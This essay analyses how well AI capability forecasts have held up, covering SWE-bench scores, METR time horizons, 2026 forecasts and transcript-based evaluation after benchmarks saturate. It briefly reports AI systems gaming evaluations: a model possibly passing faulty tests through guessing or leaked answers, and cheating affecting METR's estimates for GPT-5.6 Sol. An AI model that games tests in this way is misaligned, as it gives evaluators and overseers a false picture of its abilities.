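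The 93.9% score is also open to doubt. The reference page *SWE-bench* lists the setup as maximum reasoning effort, averaged over five trials, which differs greatly from the simple scaffold of early 2025. The score also conflicts with earlier beliefs about the highest score possible on the benchmark. Earlier in 2026, Epoch AI reported that the models it had run had solved 87% of the tasks at least once. OpenAI's audit then found serious faults in 59.4% of 138 difficult tasks, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500. OpenAI described these tasks as extremely difficult or impossible to solve, even for the most capable model or person.

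A model that scores 93.9% fails only about 30 tasks, so Mythos Preview must have passed at least 50 of those 82. It may have guessed what the faulty tests required or seen some of the answers in training, as OpenAI found other frontier models had. Some of the jump was probably real progress, since the model scored 77.8% on the harder SWE-bench Pro, up from its predecessor's 53.4%. But a forecast of when models will reach a given score can come true partly because they have learned the benchmark's answers.

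The verdict also depends on the exact target. Mythos Preview counts towards a frontier of publicly reported scores, but not towards a forecast of what customers will be able to buy, because Anthropic restricted access to it. In Epoch AI's own test series, which could also be used for grading, part of the rise in early 2026 came from a change in the test setup. On 12 February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, software environments and token limits for this benchmark, and scores improved significantly.

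### Which forecast counts?

AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, also forecast that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score was 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). A no-change forecast would have missed by 2.5 points, compared with the scenario's 10.5. The forecast covered only a few months, and because the best score rises in jumps, it often barely changes over such short periods.

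The forecast for METR's time horizon is harder to grade because the graph the project originally published contained an error. Progress in the horizon at which models succeed 80% of the time ran at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the project's forecasting model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the faster trajectory in the published graph. The first figure tests the model as its developers intended it. The second is the right one for testing what readers were told in advance, because correcting a forecast after the outcome is known would defeat the purpose of making it early.

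The overall grade also depends on how the results are combined. The AI Futures Project concludes that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, after first averaging within categories such as compute and revenue. Averaging the 15 individual predictions directly gives 75%, because seven of them concern compute. The project reasonably defends its choice on the grounds that compute matters less than capabilities for tracking progress. Fixing the rule when the forecasts were made would have settled in advance which average to use.

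### Forecasts for 2026

Most forecasts for 2026 resolve at the end of December, but some forecasters have already graded themselves. Ajeya Cotra came third in the 2025 survey and overestimated progress on every benchmark except FrontierMath. In January, Cotra forecast on Planned Obsolescence that Epoch AI's capability index would be 169 at the end of 2026, based on the record at the time, 154, and the recent pace of 15.5 points a year. Cotra also forecast that the longest METR time horizon would be 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would exceed 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40.

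The time-horizon forecast depends heavily on which part of the past the forecaster extends. Starting from the record of 4 hours 49 minutes, the long-run trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra raised this to 24 hours because recent progress looked faster. The 131-day doubling time in METR's revised series gives about 33 hours from the same starting point.

Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra judged the January forecast much too low and guessed that the true figure would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. But the revision is supported by the model's results on the 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, 14 of which it solved at least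 some of the time.

A forecast made in advance may never get a clear outcome. For example, METR's time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol were above or below 24 hours depending on how METR counted cheating. A backtest would hardly reveal this problem, because it uses outcomes that someone has already measured.

Other forecasters were also surprised in early 2026. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), two forecasters shortened their estimates of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months, saying that coding agents had progressed faster than they expected. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes several successive models as better than expected. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* uses an index built from about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks. It puts Mythos Preview about seven months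 ahead of the straight-line trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead.

These reports are not independent, since they mostly respond to the same few models. Forecasters may also be more likely to write about a surprise than about a forecast that is on track. Their verdicts can also change quickly. When the AI Futures Project graded its 2025 forecasts early in the year, it found that progress had been slower than predicted, but by its first-quarter update it was surprised by how fast progress had been.

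Cotra also made ten forecasts about practical tasks for 2026, five with an 80% chance of success and five with a 20% chance. By 13 August, AI systems had clearly achieved two of the likelier five, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They had probably achieved a third, making a simple visual novel. Of the less likely five, they had arguably achieved only one, writing a publishable mathematics paper. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) estimates, from an overall impression, that milestones are arriving 30% to 50% faster than predicted. The count so far fits the original probabilities, which implied about four of the likelier five and one of the others by the end of December.

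### Predicting beyond a saturated benchmark

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026) tested whether transcripts of models' work can still distinguish the models once their scores no longer do. Two models may both solve a problem, but one may do it more directly or recover from mistakes more easily.

The study simulated saturation with past results. It grouped models into half-year periods by release date and used each period's models as references for predicting the next period's. A task counted as saturated if the three strongest reference models all solved it. The prediction methods received only correct solutions to the saturated tasks. From these, they estimated each newer model's capability on the remaining, harder tasks, using a statistical scale that accounts for each task's difficulty.

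In the best method, a language model compared pairs of transcripts and judged which showed more ability. The table gives this method's mean squared error for 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026. The baseline assigns every new model the average capability of the reference models.

| Field | Baseline | Pairwise judging |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 2.14 | 0.14 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 0.26 |
| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.42 |
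| Science | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| All four | 1.37 | 0.26 |

Pairwise judging cut the squared error by a factor of 5.3. The typical error, its square root, fell by a factor of 2.3, from about 1.2 units to 0.5. The improvement was statistically significant only in coding and cybersecurity. Three other methods, which used features such as transcript length or scored each transcript separately, did not reliably beat the baseline overall. In coding, pairwise judging also beat the baseline on all six closed models tested, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, even though the models' reasoning was hidden.

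The baseline assumes that new models are no better than the average model of the previous half-year, so any method that detects some progress will beat it. A baseline that fitted a trend to release dates would have been harder to beat. The method also needs transcripts from the new model, so it can be used to estimate what an existing model can do, but not to forecast what next year's models will do.

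When the study repeated the test on earlier periods in mathematics and science, pairwise judging failed to beat the baseline in four of ten cases. The worst failure was in mathematics in early 2025, when reasoning models first appeared among the models to be predicted. The method underestimated all five reasoning models, with a squared error of 6.20, compared with 0.24 for the three ordinary models. Hiding the reasoning text only about halved the error. Trend lines had failed at the same point, although they use dates and scores instead of transcripts. Both approaches assume that a relationship seen in older models will hold for newer ones.

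### Rough forecasts and narrow dates

On this record, simple trends have arguably held up well enough to use. The survey's participants and the trend forecasts of Pimpale and colleagues both correctly predicted large gains in 2025. On SWE-bench Verified, a method fitted mostly to models from before the reasoning era predicted when scores would reach 90% to within about a month. Organisations have to assume something about next year's models when they plan, and on these benchmarks assuming no change was worse every time than following the trend.

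The opposing view is that the public record can't yet support narrow, dated forecasts. Costa argues that a forecast depends on the fitted curve and also on the benchmark version, the scaffold, the links between versions and the independence of the sources. A narrow interval around a date usually covers only the uncertainty in the curve. Costa accepts that a trend in release dates can be useful even when training compute is unknown, but objects to treating the other factors as if they added no uncertainty.

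The results so far support both readings, because the readings concern forecasts of different precision. The forecast that Cybench scores would roughly double in 2025 was useful even though the outcome was 16 points above the trend, but a claim that the score would land within five points of 66% would have been wrong. The successful date forecast for SWE-bench Verified had a 95% interval almost two years wide. An interval of a few months would have been right only because of one exceptional model.

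Longer forecasts are less certain still. Ho and colleagues extended their capability trend three years, to October 2028, and converted the result into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The extrapolation does not model what drives the trend or what might slow it. No published three-year forecast of frontier scores has yet come due with a target clear enough to show whether such an interval is wide enough.
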